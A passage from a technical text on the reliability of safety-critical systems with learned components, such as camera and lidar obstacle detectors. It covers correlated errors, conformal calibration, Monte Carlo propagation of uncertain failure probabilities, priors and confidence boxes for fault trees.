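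Language models also give the same wrong answers to questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time in one collection of benchmark results and 60% in another. The more accurate models agreed more on their errors. These percentages matter for voting, but they are not the probability that both models are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring that probability. All 15 of its models failed on the same 1.6% of the questions. If the models were independent, each would have to be wrong about 76% of the time for this to happen, but the best model was right on 90.5% of the questions and a majority vote on 84.3%.

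*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) reports experiments at the reinsurer Munich RE in which models trained on the same housing data always had positively correlated errors. In image classification, two networks of similar design shared many errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other kinds of model. The models were trained on small datasets and not tuned for accuracy, so the results are better evidence for the pattern than for the strength of the correlations. Using different designs seems to reduce the correlation between errors, though none of this evidence concerns a camera and a lidar.

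The argument that sensors fail independently is based on their physics. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous errors per hour and notes that confirming it directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. It proposes assuming instead that different sensors rarely make the same dangerous error. Radar, for example, works in bad weather but may be confused by metal objects, while a camera has the opposite weakness. The paper acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but argues that the camera would miss objects while the lidar would report objects that are not there. However, fog also weakens the returning laser light, so both sensors can miss distant obstacles.

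*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds it reasonable to assume that sensor failures are independent when disturbances are isolated, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but does not affect the radar. The assumption fails, for example, when software delays or freezes the data before the car combines them, or when an outside disturbance coincides with worn or misaligned sensors. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability required of flight software.

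### Conformal coverage when another part has already failed

By definition,

P(both detectors miss) = P(camera misses) · P(lidar misses, given that the camera misses).

Conformal prediction bounds the camera's miss rate at 1%, but the lidar's own 1% bound is an average over all braking situations and does not limit its miss rate when the camera misses. In a subset that makes up a share w of the situations, the lidar's miss rate can be as high as 0.01/w. If 2% of situations are foggy, the lidar can miss in half of those. The camera may miss in 1% of situations, and the lidar may miss in every one of them, even if the developers calibrated the two detectors on separate cases.

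One remedy is to calibrate the lidar only on situations in which the camera misses. The developers freeze the camera's threshold, collect fresh situations and keep the camera's misses. Calibrating on these gives a marginal bound on the lidar's miss rate given a camera miss, and the product of this bound and the camera's is valid without independence. At a 1% miss rate, 10,000 situations yield about 100 camera misses, just above the 99 needed for a 1% bound on the lidar. The product is then 10⁻⁴, which independence would have given without the extra data. Since the number of misses varies by chance, the developers need about 12,000 situations to be reasonably sure of getting at least 99.

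A second remedy is to calibrate directly for joint misses. The developers divide each detector's score by a scale fixed beforehand, take the smaller result as the score of the situation, and set one threshold for it. Both detectors miss exactly when this score exceeds the threshold, so the usual guarantee applies to joint misses. This method requires recordings in which both sensors observed the same obstacle.

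Developers can also leave both thresholds unchanged and count joint misses on new paired cases. This gives a confidence limit on the joint miss probability of the car being tested, while the two calibration methods limit the average of that probability over calibration sets.

| Method | Cases for a joint bound of 10⁻³ | Cases for a joint bound of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate the lidar on the camera's misses | about 900 | about 9,900 |
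| Calibrate the joint score | 999 | 9,999 |
| Test the frozen pair, no joint miss, 95% confidence | 2,995 | 29,956 |

The first column is probably the better choice for the braking example. A joint bound of 10⁻³ gives a top-event bound of 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 without assuming independence, and ten times as much data would lower it only to 0.0101. A system without a weak single part such as the path predictor would benefit more from the larger sample.

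Both calibration methods may also make the car less useful. If the lidar performs badly whenever the camera misses, its new threshold will be high and its prediction sets will often contain "obstacle" on a clear road, so the car will brake needlessly.

Calibrating each detector separately for each known condition takes less data. If each detector misses 1% of obstacles both in fog and in clear weather, fog no longer contributes to the covariance, and the joint miss rate returns to 10⁻⁴ provided that nothing else connects the misses. Each detector needs at least 99 obstacles in fog for calibration, which takes about 5,000 situations if fog occurs in 2% of them. This method protects only against shared causes that the developers have listed, whereas calibration on the camera's misses or on the joint event also covers unlisted causes, as long as they occur as often in the calibration data as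 on the road.

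## Monte Carlo propagation of uncertain failure probabilities

A confidence limit summarizes the evidence about a failure probability in one number. An analyst can instead give each basic event a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over its unknown failure probability, and propagate these distributions together through the tree by Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a distribution for the top-event probability, which gives a mean, a median or any percentile. How much to trust these figures depends on where the input distributions came from.

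### The sampling algorithm

1. Choose a second-order distribution for each basic event.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Put the drawn values into the top-event function and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results. Their average estimates the mean, and the 9,500th smallest estimates the 95th percentile.

In the braking example, the miscoverage of each calibrated part follows Beta(10, 990). Each run draws one possible value for each of the three failure probabilities and then evaluates the tree in the ordinary way, without simulating component failures. One run might draw 0.0112 for the camera detector, 0.0081 for the lidar detector and 0.0127 for the path predictor, which gives a top-event probability of 0.0128. Over many runs, the top-event probability has a mean of 0.0101, a median of 0.0098 and a 95th percentile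 of 0.0158.

Sampling adds its own error. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, advise nuclear operators to check the standard error of the mean, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the results and n is the number of runs. They suggest repeating the calculation with more runs until this error is small or barely changes. This checks only the mean, and the error is larger for the 95th percentile because few results fall near it. With 10,000 runs of the braking tree, the standard error is about 0.00003 for the mean and about 0.00009 for the 95th percentile. Drouin and colleagues also recommend Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input distribution into equally likely slices and draws once from each, so that fewer runs cover the whole range.

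*On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations* (1981) proposed a way to combine distributions without sampling. The method replaces every number in a risk calculation with a distribution over a few discrete values, and ordinary arithmetic with the matching operations on distributions.

The mean often needs no simulation. With independent failures, the top-event function is linear in each basic-event probability while the others stay fixed. If the draws are independent as well, the mean of the top-event probability is exactly the value of the tree at the input means:

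mean of h(p₁, …, pₙ) = h(mean of p₁, …, mean of pₙ).

Deng (2018) notes that this agreement is often observed. It can also be used to check published results. Ferdous, Khan and colleagues (2011), in *Fault and Event Tree Analyses for Process Systems Risk Analysis*, study a runaway chemical reaction that occurs if the cooling fails and the protective system does not work. With single values for the six basic events, the top event has probability 3.16 × 10⁻⁴. With triangular distributions and 5,000 runs, they report a mean of 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ and a 95th percentile of 2.31 × 10⁻⁴, so the single-value result is higher than nearly all the simulated ones. Independent draws from distributions centred on the original values cannot produce this gap. Either the distributions had much lower means than those values, or the simulation evaluated a different tree.

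### Where the distributions come from

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first large risk assessment of US nuclear plants, used lognormal distributions for component failure rates. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. This suits failure rates that analysts know only to within a factor, because a value ten times too high is then as plausible as one ten times too low. With an error factor EF, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, the logarithm has standard deviation σ = ln(EF)/1.645, and

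mean = median · exp(σ²/2).

For the Space Shuttle's burst disks, which have an error factor of 15, this gives σ = 1.65 and a mean 3.9 times the median, which matches the ratio of the two leakage rates in NASA's table.

A failure probability cannot fall below zero but can be many times higher than expected, and a few high values raise the mean but not the median. In a lognormal distribution, the mean lies at the 63rd percentile for an error factor of 3, the 76th for 10 and the 85th for 30. Drouin and colleagues report that in typical nuclear risk assessments the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. For a single lognormal distribution, that range corresponds to error factors between about 6 and 16.

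When test data exist, an analyst can use Bayes' rule to turn a prior into a posterior, the distribution that takes the data into account. The usual prior for a failure probability is Beta(a, b). After x failures in n tests, the posterior is

Beta(a + x, b + n − x),

so the prior acts like a imaginary failures and b imaginary successes. Drouin and colleagues accept Bayesian updating and expert judgement as sources of second-order distributions. They exclude frequentist methods, such as confidence limits, because these do not produce a distribution over the unknown value.

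### A percentile is not the averaged probability

The mean of the top-event distribution gives the probability of failure in the next situation, while the 95th percentile indicates how high the failure rate could be. Suppose one car maker knows that its system fails in 1% of situations, and a second thinks its system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0% or 2%. The mean is 1% for both. The probability of no failure in the next hundred situations is 0.37 for the first system and 0.57 for the second. But the second system could be failing at twice its mean rate, and only the 95th percentile, which is 2% for the second system and 1% for the first, shows this.

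US nuclear regulators mostly compare the mean with their acceptance guidelines. Drouin and colleagues defend this practice because the mean depends on the whole distribution and rises when the uncertainty is large. But if the mean lies at the 75th percentile, the true value has a one-in-four chance of being higher, according to the analyst's distribution.

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, show how much uncertain inputs can change an estimated failure probability. Their example is a structure that fails when its load exceeds its strength. Strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If these four values are exact, the failure probability is 0.0027. If each is instead lognormal with a spread of 20%, the failure probability averages 0.022, eight times as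 high, and the central 95% of its distribution runs from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.16. They then updated the distributions with five measurements of strength and five of load. The measured loads averaged 31 instead of 20, so the estimates rose, and the new 95% interval runs from 0.0037 to 0.24.

Li and colleagues conclude that the intervals narrowed. The ratio of the upper end to the lower end did fall, but the distance between them grew from 0.16 to 0.23. Their advice to report the whole distribution is better supported, because the average alone mixes the chance of failure with uncertainty about that chance.

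### Priors when nothing has failed

In the tested variant of the ten-module example, each module has 300 fresh cases and no failures, so the imaginary failures in the prior largely determine the result. Two common priors are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which adds one imaginary failure per module, and Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½), which adds half a failure. Statisticians like Jeffreys' prior because it gives the same result whether the analyst works with the probability itself, its logarithm, or any other rescaling.

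| Prior for each module | Posterior for each module | Mean of top event | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | Beta(1, 301) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.051 |
| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | Beta(½, 300½) | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | Beta(0.1, 301) | 0.0033 | 0.0023 | 0.0099 |

All three rows use the same 3,000 failure-free tests. For small probabilities, the 95th percentile is roughly that of a Gamma distribution with rate 300 and shape equal to the total number of imaginary failures (ten, five or one). In the third row, the ten modules share one imaginary failure, and the result agrees with Buehler's limit of 0.0099, which uses no prior.

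Saunders's objection to the uniform prior also applies to Jeffreys' prior. Under both priors, a module fails half the time on average, so before any tests, ten modules in series have a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand, of working. The priors still influence the result after each module has passed its 300 tests.

The choice of prior matters less once the data include several failures. If each part in the braking example had failed 9 of 999 fresh cases, the 95th percentile for the top event would be 0.0158 with the uniform prior and 0.0151 with Jeffreys' prior.

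A posterior percentile is not necessarily a confidence limit. For one module with no failures in 300 tests, Jeffreys' prior puts the 95th percentile of the failure probability at 0.0064. If the true probability were 0.0065, 14% of 300-test campaigns would have no failures, and the percentile would be too low in each of them. A 95% upper confidence limit is too low in at most 5% of campaigns.

### Calibrated components need no prior

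For a calibrated component, the distribution in step 1 is Beta(l, n+1−l), the actual distribution of miscoverage over calibration sets. Sampling from it therefore simulates many developers, each with their own calibration sets. If the sets for different components are independent and the components fail independently, the 95th percentile of the sampled results is a true 95% confidence bound, meaning that 95% of such developers end up with a system whose failure probability is below it.

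| | Ten modules, calibrated | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution for each part | Beta(1, 300) | Beta(10, 990) |
| Mean of top event | 0.033 | 0.0101 |
| 95th percentile | 0.051 | 0.0158 |
| Bonferroni limit, for comparison | 0.16 | 0.0181 |

The ten-module figure is only a third of the Bonferroni limit because the simulation accounts for how unlikely it is that all ten failure probabilities are near their upper bounds at once. In the braking example, the simulation improves only slightly on the limit because one part dominates. The means agree with the marginal bounds, as they must when the draws are independent.

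The calibrated modules and the tested modules with a uniform prior both give 0.051 because Beta(1, 300) and Beta(1, 301) are nearly identical. However, only the calibrated figure reflects actual variation in failure probability.

Dropping the assumption that the ten modules fail independently raises the percentile only to 0.052. In the braking example, dropping it raises the percentile to about 0.025, because the two detectors may then miss the same obstacles. If several parts share calibration cases, their miscoverages vary together in a way that depends on the models, so independent draws no longer reproduce the spread. The Bonferroni limits are still valid.

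Developers who later test the frozen components can use the Beta distribution as a prior, which comes from the calibration procedure, not from opinion. If the threshold is the highest of 300 calibration scores and the module then passes 300 fresh cases, its miscoverage follows Beta(1, 600), with a 95th percentile of 0.0050. The fresh test alone gives 0.0099. For all ten modules, a typical audit finds about ten failures in 3,000 cases. Combining calibration and audit then gives a 95th percentile of about 0.045, compared with 0.051 from calibration alone and 0.055 from the audit alone.

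This combination also avoids a problem with ordinary tests. Of the calibrated modules that pass their audit, 95% have failure probabilities below the stated percentile, because the Beta distribution already describes the whole population they came from. The argument fails if the developers calibrate several times and keep the calibration set that gave the smallest threshold.

### Estimate correlation

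The algorithm so far draws every basic-event probability separately, which is wrong when two probabilities come from the same data. Nuclear plants contain many similar valves and pumps that seldom fail, and Song and Kim explain in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation* that analysts pool the records of similar components and assume that they share one failure probability. If the pooled estimate is too low, it is too low for all of those components. Apostolakis and Kaplan described this effect in 1981, and nuclear analysts call it the state-of-knowledge correlation.

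Suppose a system fails only if two identical valves both fail to open, and p is their shared, uncertain failure probability. The top-event probability is p², and

mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p.

Separate draws for the two valves lose the variance term and make the mean too low. With m redundant parts, the correct mean exceeds the product of the means by a factor that depends on how uncertain p is. For a Beta(l, n+1−l) distribution with large n, the factor is close to

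l(l + 1)…(l + m − 1) / lᵐ.

This factor is m! for l = 1 and exp(σ² m(m − 1)/2) for a lognormal distribution.

| What the estimate of p rests on | Factor for two parts | Factor for three parts |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, uniform prior | 2 | 6 |
| No failures, Jeffreys' prior | 3 | 15 |
| Beta(10, 990) | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Lognormal, error factor 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Lognormal, error factor 5 | 2.6 | 18 |
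| Lognormal, error factor 10 | 7.1 | 360 |

The analyst groups the basic events whose probabilities come from the same data, and in each run the program draws one value for each group.

*Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from the US electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, gives rules for when the effect on the final result stays below 10%. If cut sets with two such parts contribute a share s of the total, and their contribution rises by a factor f, the total rises by s(f − 1). For an error factor of 3, f − 1 is 0.56, so the share can be up to 0.1/0.56, or 18%, which matches EPRI's figure. For an error factor of 10, the formula gives 1.6% and EPRI about 2%. For an error factor of 5, the formula gives 6%, so EPRI's 8% is somewhat generous.

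In the plant models that EPRI surveyed, the correlation raised the calculated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. Many cut sets contain no pair of similar parts, and in those that do, common-cause failures usually contribute more. Likewise, in the braking example, if both detectors shared one miscoverage following Beta(10, 990), the average probability of a joint miss would rise from 0.00010 to 0.00011, while a common cause behind a tenth of each detector's misses would raise it to 0.0011. EPRI warns, however, that the correlation's effect can be large for particular accidents, such as the simultaneous rupture of several similar valves.

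A model may need both common-cause failures and estimate correlation. Estimate correlation links the errors in the estimated failure probabilities but leaves the failures themselves independent. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, a common-cause group might contain the pumps of one system, while the estimate-correlation group contains every pump of that type in the plant. They also warn that, for large models, programs discard cut sets below a certain frequency before sampling starts. A cut set that looks negligible when its components have separate estimates may be hundreds of times more important when they share one.

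Calibrating two detectors on the same cases creates a weaker form of this correlation, since each detector still has its own threshold. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of M₁M₂ is at most the average of M² for a single detector, so the shared cases raise the average joint miss probability by at most 10% in the braking example. With l = 1, they could raise it by up to a factor of two.

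Under an OR gate, correlation between the failure probability estimates barely changes the mean but widens the spread. Suppose the ten modules are copies of one design, and the developers tested one copy 300 times without a failure. With a uniform prior, the mean top-event probability is 0.032, almost the same as with independent estimates, but the 95th percentile rises from 0.051 to 0.095. If they had tested all ten copies 300 times each without a failure, they would have 3,000 failure-free tests of one shared probability, and the 95th percentile would be 0.0099. Treating the copies as unrelated parts can therefore make the 95th percentile too low or too high, depending on how many copies the developers tested.

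### Does one distribution claim too much?

Ferdous and colleagues object that suitable input distributions are hard to find for most process plant components, and that the available ones are incomplete and imprecise. A simulation still requires a specific distribution for every basic event, and its output looks equally precise whether the inputs came from thousands of records or from a guess.

Drawing component failure probabilities separately can produce strong confidence in a system whose parts are untested. As an extreme case, suppose a system fails only if all ten of its parts fail, and nobody has tested any of them. If an analyst represents this ignorance with uniform distributions and draws the ten probabilities separately, the 95th percentile of the system's failure probability is 0.0044, even though the system may fail every time.

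Balch, Martin and Ferson proved a general result of this kind, the false confidence theorem, in 2019. For a continuous unknown quantity, there is always a false statement to which the posterior distribution gives at least 99% belief in at least 95% of repeated samples. The same holds for any other percentages below 100%. The proof uses the statement that the quantity lies outside a very narrow interval around its true value. This statement is false, but a continuous posterior distribution gives the interval hardly any probability, so it gives the statement a probability close to 100%.

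The motivating case was a pair of satellites that might collide. Poorer tracking data spread the distribution of the satellites' positions over a larger region, which lowers the calculated probability of a collision and makes the satellites look safer.

The same problem can arise with ordinary questions, even though Bayesians can call the proof's statement, that a failure probability avoids one tiny interval, contrived. Ten modules that each fail once in 5,000 cases together pass all 3,000 tests in about 55% of campaigns. In each of those campaigns, the uniform prior leads to 99.9% belief that the system fails more than 1% of the time, when the true figure is 0.2%. This error overstates the risk, whereas the error with the ten untested redundant parts understates it.

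A better reply is that the prior is at fault. Someone who believed that each module fails half the time on average would be right to stay pessimistic after 300 clean tests. The 95th percentile of a posterior is at or above the true probability in 95% of cases if the true probabilities vary from case to case as the prior describes, and engineers often know enough about similar parts to choose such a prior. But few can check this for a new learned component, which has no history. An analyst can at least repeat the simulation with several priors. In the ten-module example, the 95th percentile then ranges from 0.0099 to 0.051, and reporting only one of those values would hide how much the result depends on the prior. Li and colleagues recommend upper and lower bounds when information is scarce and the decision concerns safety, and distributions when data are available to update them.

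The theorem concerns belief about a fixed unknown quantity, so it does not apply to the calibrated components before they are tested. The 5% probability that the system's failure probability exceeds 0.051 is the fraction of calibration draws in which this happens.

### Software

According to EPRI, the risk-assessment programs that nuclear plants used in 2008 could carry parameter uncertainty through a tree, although some plants' models did not group shared estimates correctly. A short script that follows the five steps is enough for trees as small as the two examples.

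Newer tools differ in what they sample, so users have to check which uncertainty a program covers. Nishida (2017) presents SECOM2-DQFM-U, a Japanese code for earthquake risk at nuclear plants. The code quantifies the fault tree itself by Monte Carlo simulation, allows for correlated component failures, and calculates the uncertainty in the core damage frequency and in component importance measures.

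*Eucalyptus* (Goumiri, Peterson and Taylor, 2025) describes a program from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for a different problem, in which analysts study a system from outside and do not know all its parts. An analyst might be certain that an aircraft has a battery, but give a second battery a 50% chance of existing and a third a 25% chance. The program draws many possible trees from these chances and evaluates each one. The larger example has 21 basic components, nine of which may not exist. For it, the program drew 1,000 trees and tested each against 10,000 random combinations of failures. Learning that a component exists can raise or lower the result, since the component may be a backup or one more thing that can break. The program also accepts a list of component failure probabilities for each scenario, so an analyst could feed it values drawn from second-order distributions,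 but would still have to choose those distributions and group the shared estimates.

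## Confidence boxes and lower and upper probabilities

Monte Carlo simulation needs a distribution for every basic event, even for a part that nobody has tested. A confidence box, or c-box, uses a pair of distributions instead. The pair gives a confidence interval at any level, and the gap between the two distributions reflects the uncertainty that remains given the data. The box for an untested part covers the whole range from 0 to 1. When ten untested redundant parts each received a uniform distribution, the simulated 95th percentile of the system's failure probability was 0.0044. With c-boxes, the system's failure probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

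### The box for a failure count

If a component fails in k of n independent tests, the edges of its box are

left edge: Beta(k, n−k+1)

right edge: Beta(k+1, n−k).

If k = 0, the left edge is the single value 0, and if k = n, the right edge is the single value 1. The 95% upper limit is the 95th percentile of the right edge. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile of the left edge to the 95th percentile of the right edge. For 2 failures in 10 tests, Ferson and colleagues give the interval 0.037 to 0.507. These are the Clopper–Pearson limits, so the box adds no information about a single component, but it holds the limits for all confidence levels at once, in a form that an analyst can use in further calculations.

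The statistician David Cox described a simpler version, the confidence distribution, in 1958. It is a single distribution whose percentiles are exact confidence limits at every level. One exists for the mean of a normal distribution, but not for a failure probability, because tests produce whole numbers of failures. The left edge of the box gives values up to p a total weight equal to the chance of k or more failures when the failure probability is p. The right edge gives them a weight equal to the chance of more than k failures. The weights differ by the chance of exactly k failures, which shrinks as the number of tests grows. A calibrated component needs only one distribution, Beta(l, n+1−l), because its scores are continuous.

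In the tested variant of the ten-module example, each module's box has the edges 0 and Beta(1, 300). The confidence that a module fails at most 1% of the time is then between 95.1% and 100%, and the confidence that it fails more often is between 0 and 4.9%.

### Carrying boxes through a tree

For a coherent tree, the simulation from the previous section needs one change.

1. For each basic event, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and read off the value at that percentile on the left edge and on the right edge.
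2. Evaluate the tree twice, once with all the left values and once with all the right values.
3. Repeat many times. The left results form the left edge of the top event's box, and the right results form its right edge.

An event that appears twice in the tree uses the same random number in both places. In a coherent tree, lower inputs can never produce a higher output, so the work is only double that of an ordinary simulation. A tree with NOT gates needs a search over combinations of left and right values.

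A standard example is the pressure-tank tree from the handbook by Vesely and colleagues. A pump fills a tank, a pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer relay is the backup. The tank ruptures if the tank itself is defective, if relay K2 fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other parts (switch S1, relay K1 and the timer relay). Ferson (2019), in *Communicating probability with natural frequencies and the equivalent binomial count*, uses these test records for the six parts:

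| Part | Failures in tests | Right edge | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0 of 2,000 | Beta(1, 2000) | 0.0015 |
| Relay K2 | 3 of 500 | Beta(4, 497) | 0.0154 |
| Pressure switch | 1 of 150 | Beta(2, 149) | 0.031 |
| Switch S1 | 0 of 460 | Beta(1, 460) | 0.0065 |
| Relay K1 | 7 of 10,000 | Beta(8, 9993) | 0.0013 |
| Timer relay | 0 of 380 | Beta(1, 380) | 0.0079 |

Entering the observed failure rates gives a rupture probability of 0.0060. The boxes give the following results, with the Bonferroni method for comparison:

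| | Mean of left edge | Mean of right edge | 95% upper limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts fail independently | 0.0060 | 0.0086 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| No assumption about joint failures | 0.0060 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.047 |

The second row replaces the gate formulas with the Fréchet bounds. Relay K2 contributes the most to both rows because its failure alone can rupture the tank and it has failed three times. The independence assumption matters mainly for the pressure switch and its backups. They add less than 0.0001 to the mean of the right edge if they fail independently, but may add 0.005 without that assumption.

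Ferson also proposes translating such a result back into a failure record, so that readers without statistical training can understand it. Under independence, a box whose edges have means of 0.0060 and 0.0086 corresponds to about 2.3 failures in 390 tests of the whole tank system. Readers can see from the small number of tests that the figure is uncertain. In a survey of more than 300 online workers, most people compared such records sensibly and trusted larger samples more.

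Dependence between failures and correlation between the estimates of their probabilities can both change this result. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, treat both and report that analysts generally assume the estimates are independent without examining that assumption. Their AND gate accepts a range of correlations between two failures, applies the correlation formula from the section on dependence, and limits the result to the Fréchet bounds. For two events of probability 0.3 and 0.2, the formula would give a joint probability of −0.123 at a correlation of −1, but the lowest possible correlation is −0.33. For two detectors that each miss 1% of obstacles, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.01, so negative dependence can lower the probability that both miss by at most 0.0001.

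Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also analyse the pressure tank, with much lower failure probabilities given as ranges. The rupture probability lies between 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ if the parts fail independently, and between 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ without any assumption about joint failures. In a second version, three relays have confidence boxes from test data. The probability of meeting a target of 10⁻⁴ is at least 0.969 under independence, but could be anywhere from 0 to 1 without that assumption. They interpret these numbers as probabilities. The 0.969 is closer to a confidence level, and even that depends on the ranges for the tank and switches being correct, since those ranges do not come from counts.

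### Does the result keep its confidence level?

According to Ferson and colleagues, Michael Balch proved in 2012 that carrying independent confidence boxes through a function yields another valid box. If that is true for every function, analysts can stop using Bonferroni corrections. Cox, however, warned against calculating with confidence distributions as if they were ordinary probability distributions.

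Ferson and colleagues illustrate the gain with an easy case, the difference between the means of two groups of four measurements. Subtracting intervals with corrected confidence levels gives a 95% interval of 0.37 to 6.67, and subtracting the two confidence distributions gives 1.10 to 5.94. They also provide code to check the coverage of such intervals by simulation.

The argument for the claim has a gap. For continuous data, the true value of a quantity lies at some percentile of its confidence distribution, and over repeated samples that percentile is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100. With several independent samples, the percentiles are jointly uniform over a square or cube. A region that fills 95% of it and is chosen before seeing the data therefore contains the percentiles of the true values in 95% of repetitions. But the 95th percentile of the function's output corresponds to a region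 whose shape usually depends on the data, and the argument does not cover such regions.

Charles Stein published a counterexample in 1959. Suppose an analyst measures 100 quantities once each, with a standard error of 1, and wants the sum of their squares. Each measurement x has a normal confidence distribution centred on x, and the analyst calculates the sum from random draws from these distributions. Both the measurement errors and the random draws raise the sum of squares on average. If all the quantities equal 1, the true sum is 100, but the calculated distribution is centred near 300. Its 5th percentile, which serves as the 95% lower limit, is near 250, so the limit is almost always above the true sum.

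Unlike the square, the top-event function of a coherent tree is monotone, but monotonicity alone does not prevent the problem. Suppose a system has 100 redundant pairs, each made of two copies of one part, and fails if any pair fails. The top-event function then contains the square of each part's failure probability. If every part fails 1% of the time, the true system failure probability is 0.010. With 1,000 tests of each type of part, the box's 95% lower limit is above that value in roughly 80% of test campaigns.

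Upper limits matter more for safety, and here they err on the high side. If every part has its own test record and the parts fail independently, the top-event function is linear in each probability. On average, the mean of the right edge is then at least the true top-event probability, and the mean of the left edge is at most that probability. This rules out the systematic bias in Stein's example, but it does not prove that the 95th percentile has 95% coverage.

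When failures are rare and an OR gate's inputs have equal numbers of tests, there is a simple proof that the box's upper limit is valid. With m modules, n tests each and X failures in total, the right edge is close to a Gamma distribution with shape X + m and rate n. A valid limit based on the total count needs only shape X + 1, so the box's limit is at least as high. Fay, Proschan and Brittain (2014), in *Combining One-Sample Confidence Procedures for Inference in the Two-Sample Case*, combine two binomial confidence procedures in the same way. In their numerical studies, the resulting intervals for the difference or ratio of two proportions kept the error rate within its limit. A difference p₁ − p₂ equals p₁ + (1 − p₂) − 1, so these results also apply to the sum of two failure probabilities, which is an upper bound on an OR gate's failure probability without assuming independence.

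For an AND gate with two parts that have each passed 300 tests, the confidence box gives an upper limit of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ on the gate's failure probability, and Buehler's method gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the two parts have equal failure probabilities of up to 1%, the box's limit is too low in at most about 3% of test campaigns.

Reliability engineers studied this question long before anyone used the term confidence box. *Statistical Reliability Engineering*, by Gnedenko, Pavlov and Ushakov, lists the "method of fiducial probabilities", an older name for calculating with such distributions, among the approximate methods for parts with pass/fail tests. For parts with exponentially distributed lifetimes, it gives conditions under which the method is correct. Pavlov's *Confidence bounds for convex functions of many unknown parameters* (1980) gives conditions under which an analyst can enter limits of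 one confidence level directly into a function and keep that level. The result covers quasi-convex functions, whose value between two points never exceeds the larger of the values at those points. An analyst should therefore simulate a box's coverage before relying on it for an unusual tree, especially if several basic events share an estimate.

### Ten tested modules and Walley's model

For the ten tested modules, the box has a left edge of 0 and a 95% upper limit of 0.051, while Buehler's limit for the same 3,000 clean tests is 0.0099. The box is valid, but its limit is about five times higher than necessary because each module's right edge, Beta(1, 300), in effect adds one failure to that module's record. These added failures accumulate across modules, so Saunders's objection to the uniform prior applies here too. The Bonferroni limit is much higher, at 0.16.

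The imaginary failure is explicit in Peter Walley's imprecise beta model from the 1990s, the two-outcome version of the model that Troffaes and Coolen used for shared failures. Its family of priors is

Beta(st, s(1−t)), for every t from 0 to 1,

where s is again the fixed number of imaginary tests and t the share of them that failed. After k failures in n tests, the family's outermost members are Beta(k, n−k+s) and Beta(k+s, n−k), and the mean failure probability lies between k/(n+s) and (k+s)/(n+s). With s = 1, these outermost members are exactly the edges of the confidence box. The box is the larger set, however, because it contains every distribution between its edges. The posterior from a uniform prior lies inside the box but does not belong to Walley's family with s = 1.

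Walley recommended s = 1 or s = 2 and preferred 2, which makes the conclusions more cautious and slower to respond to data. For clean records of 300 tests per module, the 95% upper limits are:

| | One module | Ten modules |
|---|---|---|
| Walley's model, s = 1 (same as the box) | 0.0099 | 0.051 |
| Walley's model, s = 2 | 0.0157 | 0.089 |
| Buehler's method | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

A confidence guarantee requires s to be at least 1. For a single component, s = 1 reproduces the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the smallest valid one, so any smaller s gives limits that fall below the true probability more often than stated. An analyst could divide one imaginary failure among the ten modules and get back to 0.0099 for the system, but the limit for each module would then be too low. Ferson and colleagues count it as an advantage of the box that deriving it requires no choice of s.

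### Predicting the next use

A regulator may want to know how likely the next use is to fail, rather than how high the unknown failure probability might be. Nonparametric predictive inference gives lower and upper probabilities for that failure directly, without a prior or a parameter for the failure probability. Coolen (2011), in *Nonparametric predictive inference in reliability and risk*, describes the lower probability of an event as the evidence for it, and 1 minus the upper probability as the evidence against it.

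The method relies on an assumption that the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1968. When n past observations are sorted by size, the next one is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 intervals they form. To apply this to tests, the method assumes that each test produces a hidden number and that the component fails when this number exceeds an unknown threshold. After k failures in n tests, the threshold must lie in the interval just below the k highest numbers.

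- If the next number falls into one of the k gaps above that one, the component fails.
- If it falls into the threshold's own gap, the component may or may not fail.
- If it falls lower, the component works.

So the probability that the next test fails lies between

k/(n+1) and (k+1)/(n+1).

These are also the means of the confidence box's two edges.

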